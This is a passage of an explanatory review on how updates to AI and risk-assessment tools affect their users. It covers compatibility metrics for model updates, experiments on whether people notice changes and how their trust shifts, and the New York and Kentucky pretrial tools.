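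Sheng and Lu examined five updates to small, openly available models released between December 2023 and April 2025. Each update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. Of the short programming tasks they analyzed, each old version had solved between 43 and 125, and the new version failed on 10 to 17 of those. Every update therefore introduced errors on at least 8% of the tasks the old version had solved.

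*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates that reach more than 60% for some updates and tasks. The rates were high partly because, in tasks such as summarizing a conversation, a slightly lower score on a continuous measure counts as a flip even if the new summary is just as useful. Flips were more common when the new version was only slightly better overall.

The researchers also trained a small add-on to make the new version more compatible with the old one. For an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 that barely changed accuracy on a multiple-choice task, the add-on reduced new errors by about 41%. For an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 that raised accuracy by about 8 points on another task, new errors became slightly more common.

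Other methods set a limit on new errors, or keep the old version running and choose between the two versions' predictions case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes these methods and applies a limit to a different kind of change, teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer. The model may also start declining questions it used to answer correctly, so the method sets the threshold for declining according to how many correct answers the model would lose.

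Sheng and Lu also tested whether new errors are predictable. On multiple-choice questions, the new errors mostly appeared where the old version had been unsure. If we pair a question whose answer became wrong with one whose answer stayed right, the old version was less confident about the first in 74% to 84% of pairs. On the programming tasks, the figure was 44% to 64%, not far from the 50% expected by chance. A user who double-checked answers whenever the old version seemed unsure would therefore check many of the newly wrong multiple-choice answers after the update, but would have little idea which programs to check.

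The new version's own confidence was a better guide to new errors in multiple-choice questions, with figures of 82% to 85%, but only on questions that the old version had answered correctly. Users often don't know which questions those are, and the figures fell to between 59% and 63% across all questions.

Sheng and Lu tried using a warning signal to pick the riskiest 10% of questions and send them back to the old version. This fixes some new errors but loses some of the new version's improvements. Only one of the three examples they describe produced a clear net gain. The gain was 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 programming tasks, and they chose the warning signal after seeing the results.

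These results may not apply to a clinician asking a much larger model about a patient. Sheng and Lu also set the models to give the same answer every time. In ordinary use, a language model may give different answers to the same question, so one wrong answer after an update doesn't prove that the update caused it. Sheng and Lu cite Cacioli (2026), who argues that asking each version the same question repeatedly gives a more reliable measure.

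### What a score without users leaves out

All of these measures compare the two versions with each other, so they don't measure whether the doctor would have accepted the wrong advice, which matters most in the readmission example. Suppose the new version's 20 errors were all among younger patients for whom the old version had been right, and the doctor still checked every prediction about younger patients. She would catch all 20 errors, but the compatibility score would still be 97.9%.

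The score also does not count the errors that an update corrects, so a new version identical to the old one scores a perfect 1. Siddappa and colleagues therefore report both the share of old mistakes that an update fixes and the share of correct orderings that it reverses.

New errors also differ in how much harm they cause. The score counts a missed case of sepsis the same as a false alarm. A hospital could give more weight to the worse mistake, but it would still need to know which advice its staff would follow.

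One way to include users is to assume how they behave and train the model for the results the user and the system would achieve together. Bansal and colleagues tried this with an imaginary user who earns one point for accepting right advice and loses one for accepting wrong advice. The user can also solve the problem alone, which always gives the right answer but loses half a point for the effort. This user should accept advice only when the system is at least 75% confident.

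For predictions of reoffending, this training raised the team's expected score from 0.485 to 0.500, while the logistic regression model's accuracy fell from 67% to 50%. But the user would also score 0.500 by solving every problem alone. The training seems to have improved the expected score by producing a model that was almost never confident enough for the user to follow. For hospital deaths, the expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, but the score based on actual outcomes fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

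The imaginary user also believes whatever confidence the system reports and has no expectations from an earlier version, so an update can't mislead them the way it misleads the doctor in the readmission example. When Bansal and colleagues updated Marvin in the CAJA game, real players carried over their old expectations, and an incompatible update lowered their scores even though it made Marvin more accurate.

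## Experiments that change the AI system during use

Bansal and colleagues had people play 150 rounds of the CAJA game and raised the accuracy of Marvin, the game's AI adviser, from 80% to 85% at round 75. For one group, the pattern of Marvin's errors stayed the same. For a second group, it changed in a way compatible with what players had learned. For a third, the new version made errors on objects the old one had got right.

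### What new errors cost an expert player

The table uses the game's payoffs of 4 and 16 cents to show how much a player could lose, measured in average earnings per round. The calculation assumes the extreme case, where all errors after the incompatible update are new, and that the compatible update only removes errors.

| Player | Before the update | After the compatible update | After the incompatible update |
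|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every verdict | 0 cents | 1.0 cents | 1.0 cents |
| Knows the old errors and plays as before | 3.2 cents | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Has also learned the new pattern | Not applicable | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

A player who knew the old errors perfectly would accept 80% of Marvin's verdicts and press "compute" for the rest. After the incompatible update, she would accept correct verdicts 65% of the time and wrong ones 15% of the time, so she would earn 65% × 4 − 15% × 16 = 0.2 cents on average. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted every verdict would earn five times as much. As in the readmission example, the update hurts the people who had learned the most.

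While players in the incompatible group were relearning, their scores fell below the line that Bansal and colleagues drew for a game with no update. Even a player who learned the new errors quickly would struggle to make up the loss, because she would then earn only 0.2 cents a round more than before the update. At that rate, each new error she accepted would take 80 rounds to earn back, and only 75 were left. She could therefore finish with less money than she would have had without the update, despite earning more per round by the end.

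The no-update line is an extrapolation, because no group played all 150 rounds with the old Marvin. The update may have done more harm than the line suggests if players would have kept improving with the old version, or less if they would have become tired or bored. The players were also online workers with no expertise to rely on when Marvin changed.

Players could hardly have detected the update by counting errors. Over 75 rounds, Marvin makes about 15 errors at 80% accuracy and about 11 at 85%, a difference that could easily be luck. But an error on an object that Marvin had always got right is easy to notice as soon as the player loses 16 cents. By pressing "compute", players could also discover that Marvin had become reliable on objects where they had stopped trusting it.

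### Whether people notice an unannounced change

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether people can detect a change in an AI system from its output. They asked 252 people to identify sitters in portraits from the American Civil War. A face-recognition model searched a database for similar faces, and participants decided which of the results, if any, showed the same person. Each participant did eight searches, and for each one the software randomly selected either a model Microsoft released in 2017 or its 2021 successor.

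In a small test by the researchers, the old model returned an average of about 378 faces and the new one about 20. After each search, participants saw the number of results and the waiting time for both that search and the previous one, and they rated how similar the two models seemed. This led them to look for a change, which a nurse on a busy ward has no particular reason to do.

Their answers were correct 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were right 57% of the time when the model had changed and 38% of the time when it had not. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at identifying a change than at recognizing that nothing had changed. But people reported a change in 62% of the cases where there was none, slightly more often than the 57% where there was one, so they seem to have tended to answer "different" without being able to detect the switch. Nearly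 every search used a new portrait, which could have made the results look different whichever model produced them.

People mostly relied on how accurate each search had seemed. The more their accuracy ratings for two searches differed, the more likely they were to say that the model had changed. Waiting time had no significant effect, although the researchers had slowed some searches to 12 seconds to see whether people would use speed as a cue. The number of results had no significant effect either, even though it would have been an excellent clue. Apparent accuracy is a much worse clue, because it depends on the portrait as well as the model. If the database contains no other picture of the soldier in the portrait, even a good model can return only pictures of other people.

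The switch still affected people who couldn't detect it. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the new model's accuracy at 34 on average and the old model's at 18. With the new model, they scrolled through about 12 fewer results and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. Believing that the model had changed led them to scroll through about two more results, but otherwise made almost no difference to what they did.

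Participants did slightly better with the new model, finding 62.6% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56.1% in the old model's. About 81% of the matches they declared were correct with either model. When the results contained no correct match, they were about equally likely to declare a false one with either model. The improvement may have come from having shorter lists to search, and benefiting from shorter lists requires no knowledge of either model.

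Participants had no stable period in which to learn where either model failed, because the model could switch at every search. The experiment so far can't show what an unannounced update does to someone with settled expectations. But it suggests that a hospital couldn't rely on staff to report that a system had changed, even if the change was already affecting their work.

### Comparing two versions side by side

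Mohanty and colleagues also studied ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in such portraits. The site had just added the 2021 model alongside the older one, and users could switch between them with a button. The participants knew that one model was new, but not how it differed. Over two weeks, each person investigated ten photos with both models and kept a diary.

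They preferred the new model for 54 photos and the old one for 27, and liked both equally for 19. Some liked the new model's short lists, and one said that 350 possible matches were too many to scroll through. Others enjoyed searching the longer lists, which might contain an unexpected match. One user found that the old model ranked a particular face second while the new model missed it altogether.

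These users had experience with the old model, knew about the new one and could run both on the same photo. They still disagreed about what had changed. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought it looked at hairstyles first. A third suspected that it could read words written on the photos. Some users thought the old model was slower, probably because it returned more faces, but both took the same time.

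Doctors would usually have less to go on, because a hospital normally replaces the old version and staff have to compare the new one with their memory of it. The diary study did not measure whether users made more correct identifications once they could compare versions, and ten volunteers keen enough to keep a diary are not typical users. But it suggests that people can know about an update, examine it closely and still form incompatible beliefs about it.

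### Announcing an update after errors

An announcement can also change how much people trust a system even if it contains no information about the system's errors. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge whether an AI had correctly identified a series of 30 shapes or animals. Half of the pictures showed something familiar, such as a circle or a cat. The rest showed obscure animals, such as a ptarmigan, or shapes the researchers had invented. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten.

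Before the last ten trials, one group read a message saying that the AI's model had been updated, followed by a six-second pause to make the update believable. Other groups read an apology, a denial of responsibility or a promise to do better, and one group read nothing.

On a seven-point scale, trust had fallen from 3.9 to 3.2 among people judging shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 among people judging animals. In both tasks, people who had read about an update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more by the end than people who had read no message. They also trusted it more than participants had after the first ten trials, although its accuracy was the same as it had been then. The apology was the next most effective message, and the denial was the least effective.

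All four messages acknowledged that the person's trust had fallen and ended by expressing hope that they could trust the AI again. This appeal may have influenced people, but it can't explain why the update message worked better than the promise. Each group had only 30 people per task, but the same pattern appeared in both tasks, which makes the result more convincing.

The group that read nothing got the same improvement, so this comparison tests the effect of announcing a change. But the improvement was large, and Pareek and colleagues did not test the message with a version that was no better or that made new errors. If the word "updated" raises trust by itself, it could do so in those cases too, and the doctor in the readmission example might become even less likely to check the advice about elderly patients.

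Participants used the AI's recent performance to decide when to follow it. If it had just identified a familiar picture correctly, the odds that they would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 60% higher. This is a sensible strategy for someone who can't check the answer, but participants still couldn't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Their judgments about unfamiliar pictures were right only about half the time, no better than chance.

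### New explanations for the same advice

Users may also judge an update by whether the system's reasons make sense to them. Wang and Yin (2023) tested this in *Watch Out for Updates* by changing a model's explanations while giving every group the same advice. In one experiment, 361 online workers decided whether mushrooms were poisonous. In two others, 394 and 412 workers predicted whether borrowers would default on loans.

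Each participant worked through 30 cases. For each case, the model made a prediction and highlighted the two facts that contributed most to it. After 15 cases, participants learned that the model was being updated. For one group, the explanations after the update matched the old model's. For the other groups, they shared about half of their highlighted facts with the old ones, or almost none. Participants never found out which predictions were right.

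Before the update, Wang and Yin checked what people had learned. The first 15 cases repeated three patterns, such as "a smooth cap and close gills mean poisonous." In a multiple-choice test on these patterns, only 27% to 29% of participants in each experiment answered all three questions correctly. The test covered only what the model would predict, and learning when a model will be wrong is usually harder. Many users may therefore have only vague expectations of the model for an update to disrupt.

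People generally noticed when the explanations changed, especially if they had learned the old patterns. In one of the loan experiments, only people who had learned them clearly noticed the change.

Whether participants' trust changed depended on what they already believed about the task. In the mushroom task, which most people know little about, trust did not depend on how much the explanations had changed. For loans, a survey of 184 other workers had shown which facts people considered relevant. One loan experiment began with explanations that most people would find strange, based on facts such as the borrower's state and the month of the loan, and moved towards sensible ones, based on facts such as income and credit score. The other experiment reversed this order.

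The table compares people whose explanations changed most with those whose explanations stayed the same. The figures are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change in the explanations | Trust, all participants | Trust, those who had learned all three patterns | Satisfaction, all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| From strange to sensible | +0.27 (0.00 to 0.53) | +0.52 (0.07 to 0.97) | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) |
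| From sensible to strange | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.52 (−0.90 to −0.10) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |

The effects on trust are uncertain across all participants but clearer among those who had learned the old patterns. Wang and Yin found no reliable effect in any of the three experiments on how often people's final answers agreed with the model's.

That was probably the right response. Every group received the same advice, so participants who saw strange explanations had no more wrong advice to reject than anyone else. A survey would have suggested that one update had gone well and the other badly, although they differed only in the explanations people saw. However, the researchers counted agreement even when a person had already reached the same answer alone, so their measure could have missed a small change in the model's influence.

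Participants who thought the explanations had changed more tended to think the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people assume an update is an improvement, as companies always claim about new products, and treat a bigger change as a bigger improvement. Participants reported both beliefs in the same questionnaire, so we can't be sure that one led to the other. But Wang and Yin also cite a study by Smith-Renner and colleagues in which novices expected an AI model to correct its own errors over time.

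### Judging whether an update helped

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can recognize an update that isn't an improvement. Its 280 participants trained a program to move around a grid, where it gained points for collecting blue and green balls and lost them for collecting red ones or entering lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the program play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then chose a ready-made version that agreed best with their corrections and offered it as an update.

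These updates often failed to improve the program. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the program's score on the board where the person had corrected it, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 different boards. Someone who tested an update only on familiar cases would therefore be too optimistic about it.

Three other groups watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw both versions play on the board its members had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. The researchers had told these participants that an update could make the program worse.

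When an update failed to improve the program overall, people who watched the familiar board kept the old version 42% of the time, compared with 73% for people who watched the most revealing board. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations. People who saw the familiar board were more likely to say that the demonstrations showed how their corrections had changed the program, although they made worse decisions about whether to accept the update.

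At the end, participants could let the program play for a cash bonus or play themselves. Among participants who had seen the most revealing boards, those who let the program play had better programs than those who didn't. Solomon and colleagues did not find this difference in the other groups. Demonstrations that focused on differences may have helped people decide when to rely on the program, as well as which version to choose.

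The researchers could pick the most revealing board only because they knew how both versions would score on every board. A developer who knew that one version was worse overall could decide not to release it. The method would be more useful for an update that is better overall but worse for some patients. A hospital could show staff past cases on which the two versions disagreed, including cases from the groups for whom the new version does worse, along with what happened to the patients. Clinicians might judge updates more skeptically than these participants did, because the updates wouldn't result from their own corrections.

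### Why noticing, trust and correct reliance can come apart

The table compares the experiments on whether people noticed a change, what they said about the system, and whether they relied on it correctly. A dash means the experiment's main results don't address that outcome.

| Experiment | Noticing | Stated trust or rated accuracy | Correct reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | — | — | Scores fell below the estimated no-update line while players learned the new errors |
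| Mohanty and colleagues, unannounced switches | No better than chance | New model rated more accurate | Slightly more matches found, with no fewer false ones |
| Pareek and colleagues | One group was told of an update | Rose above its starting level after the message | About half of judgments on unfamiliar pictures were right |
| Wang and Yin | Most clearly among people who had learned the old patterns | Followed how sensible the loan explanations seemed | Agreement with the advice did not change, and neither did the advice |
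| Solomon and colleagues | Told of every update, but often misjudged whether it helped | Highest after the most revealing demonstrations | The decision to let the program play matched its quality best after those demonstrations |

These outcomes can change independently because they depend on different information. To notice an update, a user must see a difference between versions and attribute it to the system rather than the cases. Trust is an overall opinion, and a message or a strange explanation can change it even if the advice stays the same. To rely on the system correctly, a user needs to know which recommendations to reject.

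Noticing an update can make decisions worse. After the incompatible update, an expert CAJA player who notices nothing and plays as before earns 0.2 cents a round. If she notices the change, loses confidence in Marvin and computes every answer herself, she earns nothing. If she hears that Marvin has improved and starts accepting every verdict, she earns 1 cent. She can earn the full 3.4 cents only by finding out where the new errors are.

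These results come almost entirely from members of the public working for less than an hour, and none of the five experiments recruited clinicians or judges. Expertise could help, since Wang and Yin cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who knew the subject adjusted their trust as they watched a system perform over time. But the loan experiments suggest that expertise could also mislead, because people with expectations about a task trusted a model more when its reasons matched them, and experts have stronger expectations than most. A doctor might trust an update whose explanations fit medical training, and distrust one that had found a real but unfamiliar pattern, without learning which patients either version gets wrong.

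## Deployed tools that changed, and what their users were told

In an experiment, researchers can change an AI system and keep everything else the same. But when a court or hospital changes a tool, the law, the paperwork or the people being assessed often change at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how users responded to the new version itself. Bail courts in Kentucky and New York City both changed tools alongside other changes like these.

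### Kentucky judges and their earlier habits

A 2011 law in Kentucky led judges to use risk assessment much more before trial. The Intercept (2020), drawing on a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessments became mandatory. The increase was larger among people the tool rated as low or moderate risk, as we would expect if judges were using the scores.

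By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also noticed judges overriding the tool.

Habit could explain why release rates fell, but so could judges' reactions to the missed court dates they saw. Suppose a judge used to release 50 of every 100 defendants without bail and now releases 63. Even if the same proportion miss court, the judge will see about a quarter more missed court dates among people released without bail. A judge who remembers the missed dates but doesn't work out the rate could conclude that the tool is too lenient and release fewer people.

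Kentucky also replaced the tool during this period, so judges in 2011 and 2016 were responding to different advice. Anyone who had learned about the first tool's mistakes would have had to start again with the second. Statewide release rates can't separate this effect from fading interest in the law.

Even so, data like these were rare at the time. Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, complained that there was virtually no evidence on how such tools affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) discuss Kentucky alongside Virginia, where judges also appeared to use a risk tool less over time. They argue that the tools' effects depend crucially on how judges use them.

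### New York's redesign of 2019

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), a nonprofit organization, interviews people after arrest and scores how likely they are to return to court. Its main recommendation is whether to release them on recognizance, which means on a promise to return, without bail or supervision. The agency replaced its 2003 scoring system in November 2019. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Fox and Peterson, 2020) describes both versions and compares what each would have recommended for people arrested in earlier years.

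| | 2003 tool | 2019 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Facts used | Six, four of them about community ties | Eight, two of them about community ties |
| Range of scores (higher is safer) | −13 to +12 | 0 to 25 |
| Recommended for release on recognizance | +7 or more | 19 or more, and some scores from 12 to 18 |
| Not recommended | +2 or less | 11 or less |
| Share of people recommended | 34.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of people not recommended | 46.4% | 7.2% |

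The new version would therefore have given a more lenient recommendation to more than half of all defendants. The scale also changed, so a score between 7 and 11, which used to earn a recommendation for release, now counts against it. A judge who still read scores the old way would think a defendant with an 11 was among the safest. In the new tool's first months, only 62% of people with scores from 9 to 11 attended all their court dates. The form prints a recommendation beside the score, which should prevent most such mistakes.

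The designers wanted to recommend release for as many people as possible without increasing the projected number of missed court dates. They applied this limit separately to misdemeanors, nonviolent felonies and violent felonies, so each has its own cutoff. Someone with a score of 17 gets a recommendation for release if the charge is a misdemeanor or a nonviolent felony. If the charge is a violent felony, the judge sees "consider all options", although the printed expected attendance rate is the same. The recommendation is therefore partly a policy choice, so a judge who treated "consider all options" as a sign of higher risk would be misreading it.

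### What the new form told judges

The design firm ideas42 redesigned the paper form that judges receive and tested a draft in focus groups with judges. The form lists each fact about the defendant, the evidence for it, the points it carries and the total score. It also gives the share of people with the same score who attended every court date, and a key showing how the score and the charge produce the recommendation. If a lawyer finds an error in the defendant's record, the court can correct the score immediately.

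The attendance rate shows judges how often people with a given score return to court, which they would otherwise need years of cases to learn. If the rate is 90%, a judge who releases everyone with that score should expect about one in ten to miss a date. But the features that Fox and Peterson list do not include what the old tool would have recommended for the same person. A judge would soon notice that the new tool recommended release for far more people, but could not tell from the form alone which kinds of defendant those were.

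### Why the first results can't show a change

Between November 12, 2019 and March 17, 2020, the new tool recommended release on recognizance in 85% of 25,300 cases. Fox and Peterson report that judges' decisions were often in line with its recommendations, and ideas42's *Redesigning NYC’s Pretrial Release Assessment* says the two were generally consistent. Neither gives comparable figures for the old tool, so these results don't show that the redesign changed judges' decisions.

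Even matching figures could mislead, because the same decisions would look lenient compared with the old tool's recommendations and harsh compared with the new tool's. Judges released about 72% of people on recognizance in those months, roughly twice the share the old tool would have recommended but less than the share the new tool recommended.

Suppose a judge releases 72 of every 100 defendants on recognizance and decides every case the same way after the tool is updated. If the old version recommended release for 35 of them, the judge might have released 33 of those, or 94%. If the new version recommends release for 88, the judge might release 69 of those, or 78%. The share of release recommendations the judge follows drops by 16 points, although the judge's decisions haven't changed. To measure how judges respond to the update, researchers would need to score the same defendants with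 both versions and see whether decisions moved toward the new recommendations.

The timing makes this harder, because a new state law ended bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies on January 1, 2020, and the pandemic stopped the assessments in March. ideas42 dates the use of the new tool from January 2020, but the agency had introduced it borough by borough between November 12 and December 2, 2019. During those 20 days, some boroughs used the new version while others still used the old one. At the average rate of the first months, about 4,000 cases would have come up in that time, which is enough to detect a large effect on judges' decisions before the law changed, but not a small one.

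The New York City Criminal Justice Agency also planned to compare what was said about the tool in court before and after the redesign. Its *Release Assessment Validation Plan* describes observers who recorded whether a judge or lawyer mentioned the tool, disputed its information or questioned it. They observed thousands of cases in 2018, and more in 2019 just before the redesign. This comparison would measure attention to the tool more directly than release rates can. But a judge may read the form without mentioning it, and the new bail law could also change what people say in court.

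An earlier study, *Evaluation of CJA's New Release-Recommendation System* (Siddiqi, 2007), focused on whether the tool worked as intended. It compared data from before and after the 2003 system came into use and found that the scores, risk categories and rates of missed court dates were consistent. A tool can pass a test like this even if judges misunderstand or ignore it.

### Less agreement with an unchanged tool

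*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) followed the tool's use through 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The table shows how often judges granted release on recognizance when the tool recommended it, combining these results with those from the first months. The two studies selected cases slightly differently, so small differences between the first column and the others may not mean much.

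| Most serious charge | November 2019 to March 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 89% | 84% | 82% |
| Nonviolent felony | 67% | 54% | 50% |
| Violent felony | 44% | 31% | 30% |

Most of the fall in the rate for violent felonies happened within 2020. The rate was 44% until the pandemic began and 33% in the last three months of that year.

The tool's performance doesn't explain this. *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) retested the tool on cases from 2022 and 2023. According to Goh and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.796, better than on the 2014 cases used in an earlier test. Among people whom courts released after the tool recommended release on recognizance, 90% attended every court date.

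When the pandemic disrupted the courts, judges decided for a time without any assessment, which may have helped them get used to doing so. In 2022, the state also told judges to consider three more factors in every case, including any history of using or possessing firearms. That could have lowered agreement from then on, but it can't explain the drop in 2020.

Citywide figures also don't show the differences between courts that use the same tool and form. For nonviolent felonies, judges followed recommendations for release 72% of the time in the Bronx and about 40% of the time in Manhattan. Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people against the tool's advice, which suggests they were more lenient in general rather than more trusting of the tool. Between 2021 and 2023, agreement for violent felonies fell from 38% to 27% in Queens but rose from 26% to 35% on Staten Island.

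### What judges seem to count twice

Judges were less likely to follow a recommendation for release if the person had earlier convictions or warrants. They were roughly half as likely to follow it for people with no current address as for people who had spent at least three years at their last two addresses. The score already accounts for criminal history and housing, so judges seem to have counted the same facts twice, as Green and Chen's volunteers did.

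Green and Chen's volunteers may not have known what their score included, but the New York form prints each fact with its points. Either many judges don't read that part of the form, or seeing that a fact is in the score doesn't stop people from counting it a second time. Goh and colleagues could not tell which, because their data don't show whether judges looked at the assessment. Judges might agree with it in misdemeanor cases because they would have released most of those people anyway.

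In violent felony cases, judges followed recommendations for release 43% of the time for white defendants, 32% for Hispanic defendants and 26% for Black defendants. Goh and colleagues attribute the gap to judges giving too much weight to facts such as criminal history and housing. But after the researchers accounted for these and other differences, the gap between white and Black defendants shrank only from 17 percentage points to 9, which leaves more than half of it unexplained.

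Judges departed from the tool most often in weapons cases. They followed its recommendations for release in 11% of violent felony cases involving firearms or other weapons, compared with 48% of those involving assault. An earlier study of New York cases found that people charged with felony weapons offenses were more likely to attend court than others, after accounting for other factors. Under New York law, judges must base their decisions on whether the person will return to court, and they cannot set bail because of danger to the public. Some judges may mistakenly believe that people charged with weapons offenses won't return. Others may be worried about violence, which the tool does not predict.

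Goh and colleagues call the extra weight on criminal history and housing "statistically unjustified." Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because nobody knows whether the people who stayed in jail would have returned to court. Judges set bail or ordered detention for 41% of the people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended releasing. Suppose 35 of every 100 such people stayed in jail, and 80% of them would have attended every court date if released, compared with 92% of the 65 who were released. If all 100 had been released, about 88% would have attended every date. Judges would then have been partly right about whom to hold, but most of the people they held would have returned to court.

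Goh and colleagues recommend training judges and regularly sending them information about the tool. They single out the mistaken belief that people charged with violent felonies are less likely to return to court. In New York and nationwide, released people facing those charges are more likely to return, even after accounting for other differences. Correcting this belief would probably help judges more than giving them another figure for the tool's overall accuracy, because they would know which of their overrides to reconsider.

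### The 2026 refresh

On March 2, 2026, the New York City Criminal Justice Agency announced in *Updating the Data* (2026) that it had updated the data on how often people return to court. The agency said its aim was to make decisions as accurate and fair as possible. The notice does not list the old and new rates. The agency's reference card, *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), explains the parts of the score and the features of the form.

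Since the redesign, the agency had planned to replace the attendance rates on the form once it had enough recent cases. If it changed only those rates, every defendant would keep the same score and recommendation, so both kinds of compatibility score described earlier would be perfect. The update could still change decisions. A judge who releases anyone with at least a 90% chance of returning would stop releasing people with a score of 20 if the rate printed for that score fell from 91% to 88%. A colleague who reads only the recommendation would decide as before.

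An update like this is unusually easy to explain. The form already lists attendance rates by score, so the agency could print the old and new rates side by side to show judges everything that had changed. The changes are probably small for the highest-scoring defendants, because 96% of people with the top score attended every court date in the 2022 and 2023 cases. They may be larger at the bottom of the scale, where fewer than half did.

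### Advice on testing court tools again

*Risk Validation*, the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's guidance on such checks, is not legally binding. It recommends that agencies monitor their tools periodically, improve them if possible, and check them at short intervals if local practice or the population changes noticeably. It does not set a fixed interval.

The guidance distinguishes two properties that matter for what users learn. Discrimination is how well a tool separates people who will have the outcome from people who won't, and calibration is whether the outcome occurs for about 40% of the people given a 40% risk. A tool can have good discrimination and poor calibration. New York's refresh corrects calibration, whereas its 2019 redesign also changed how the tool ranked people. The guidance also recommends checking how often a tool wrongly rates people as high or low risk, and how it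 performs for different groups. These checks would help agencies find where a tool fails, but the guidance does not recommend telling judges the results or explaining what changed in a new version.

New York's experience suggests that retesting can be slow. The developers built the 2019 tool from arrests between 2009 and 2015, and the law changed within weeks of the tool's introduction. By the guidance's reasoning, the tool needed an early check. The agency published early results in 2020, but the pandemic had interrupted most of the cases, and the agency didn't publish its full study until May 2025. In the meantime, judges had no up-to-date account of the tool's accuracy under the new law.

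### Hatherley's argument about update opacity

A New York judge can compare the 2003 and 2019 rules to work out why the same person gets a different recommendation, but a doctor can't do this with two versions of a neural network with millions of numerical weights. Hatherley argues that this is a separate problem from not knowing why a model gives a particular answer. Even a perfect explanation of the current version's answer would not explain why the previous version gave a different one for the same inputs.

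He begins with updates that correct for drift, because even small changes in training can have large effects. He cites work by Shen and colleagues on how adding data can make a model less accurate overall, or worse for the group it already serves worst. Work by Søgaard suggests that even the order of the training cases can matter. Two versions of a model will therefore disagree about some patients, and a doctor has to choose between their answers without being able to examine the reasons for either.

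Hatherley expects three kinds of harm. Users may take longer to learn in which cases the new version fails, they may become mentally exhausted and defer to the system, or they may assume that the latest version is better. The experiment in which announcing an update raised trust makes the third worry more plausible.

Doctors may still need reasons even if they know which version is more reliable, because reliability depends on the group considered. Hatherley raises this as an objection to computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in accepting a system's output if the system is demonstrably reliable. A system may outperform doctors across the whole population but not in one community or for one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. He applies this to disagreements between doctors and systems, but it applies equally well to two versions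 of a system. In the readmission example, overall accuracy doesn't tell the doctor which version to believe about an 80-year-old.

The evidence for some of these harms is thin. Hatherley's claim that updates cause steep drops in performance rests on Bansal and colleagues' experiment with the CAJA game. He also assumes, plausibly, that users would adapt faster if they understood how the model's reasoning had changed, but the experiments with job applicants and with the writing assistant give some reason to doubt this. Users may need to know where the new version fails much more than they need to know why it fails.

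Hospital users can also carry over beliefs from a different product, as some TREWS users seem to have done from the alert it replaced. An explanation of TREWS might not have corrected those beliefs unless it covered how TREWS differed from the old alert.

### Whether people change their advice in the same way

Hatherley considers the objection that he holds AI to a double standard, since colleagues also change their minds without saying why, and medical guidelines change often, sometimes for reasons that doctors don't know.

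He replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. He also thinks the problem is worse for AI. A colleague can answer questions about a change of mind and is less likely to give very different advice because of one small new fact. An AI system may also affect millions of decisions, and its users already tend to follow it too readily.

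These replies work better for colleagues than for guidelines, which can't answer questions and also affect very large numbers of patients. The more important difference may be that a guideline is written down, so a doctor can compare the old text with the new and see which patients now get different treatment, even if nobody explains why. If a hospital could produce a similar comparison for an updated model, that would remove much of the practical difficulty without explaining the model's reasoning.

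### Remedies that look only at the current version

Hatherley argues that several existing ways of making opaque models easier to use don't solve this problem. Explanation software can highlight the parts of a scan that influenced a diagnosis, but it describes only the current version of the model. It also approximates the model's reasoning and can make a bad answer look convincing. Researchers have found that such software can produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

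Model cards, short documents about a model's performance and limitations, could describe an update. But developers often neglect to revise them, and even a revised card may be too general to help with a particular patient. Testing a new version before release is essential, but a better test score doesn't guarantee that users will make better decisions.

How much users could be told also depends on how a hospital manages updates. In what Hatherley calls conventional updating, developers fix problems that users report or an occasional audit finds. Relying on users' reports may leave some problems unfixed for a long time, as the faulty scores at the Allegheny County hotline suggest. In dynamic updating, developers monitor performance continuously but still release each update separately, so they have an opportunity to inform users with each release. They may not have that opportunity with continuous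 updating.

### Three ways to explain or limit a change

Hatherley proposes three remedies aimed at updates. The first is a bi-factual explanation, which compares two things that actually happened. For example, a doctor could ask why the current version diagnosed one condition when an earlier version had diagnosed another in a similar patient. The judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study ignored hypothetical changes. A comparison between two real patients might seem more relevant, but the study did not include one.

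Bi-factual explanations would still be approximations, so they could explain a change neatly but wrongly and lead doctors to trust wrong advice. They would also give doctors more to read. Doctors would also have to notice that two answers conflict before asking for an explanation. Months may separate two similar patients, and in Mohanty and colleagues' experiment people couldn't reliably tell that a model had changed even between consecutive searches.

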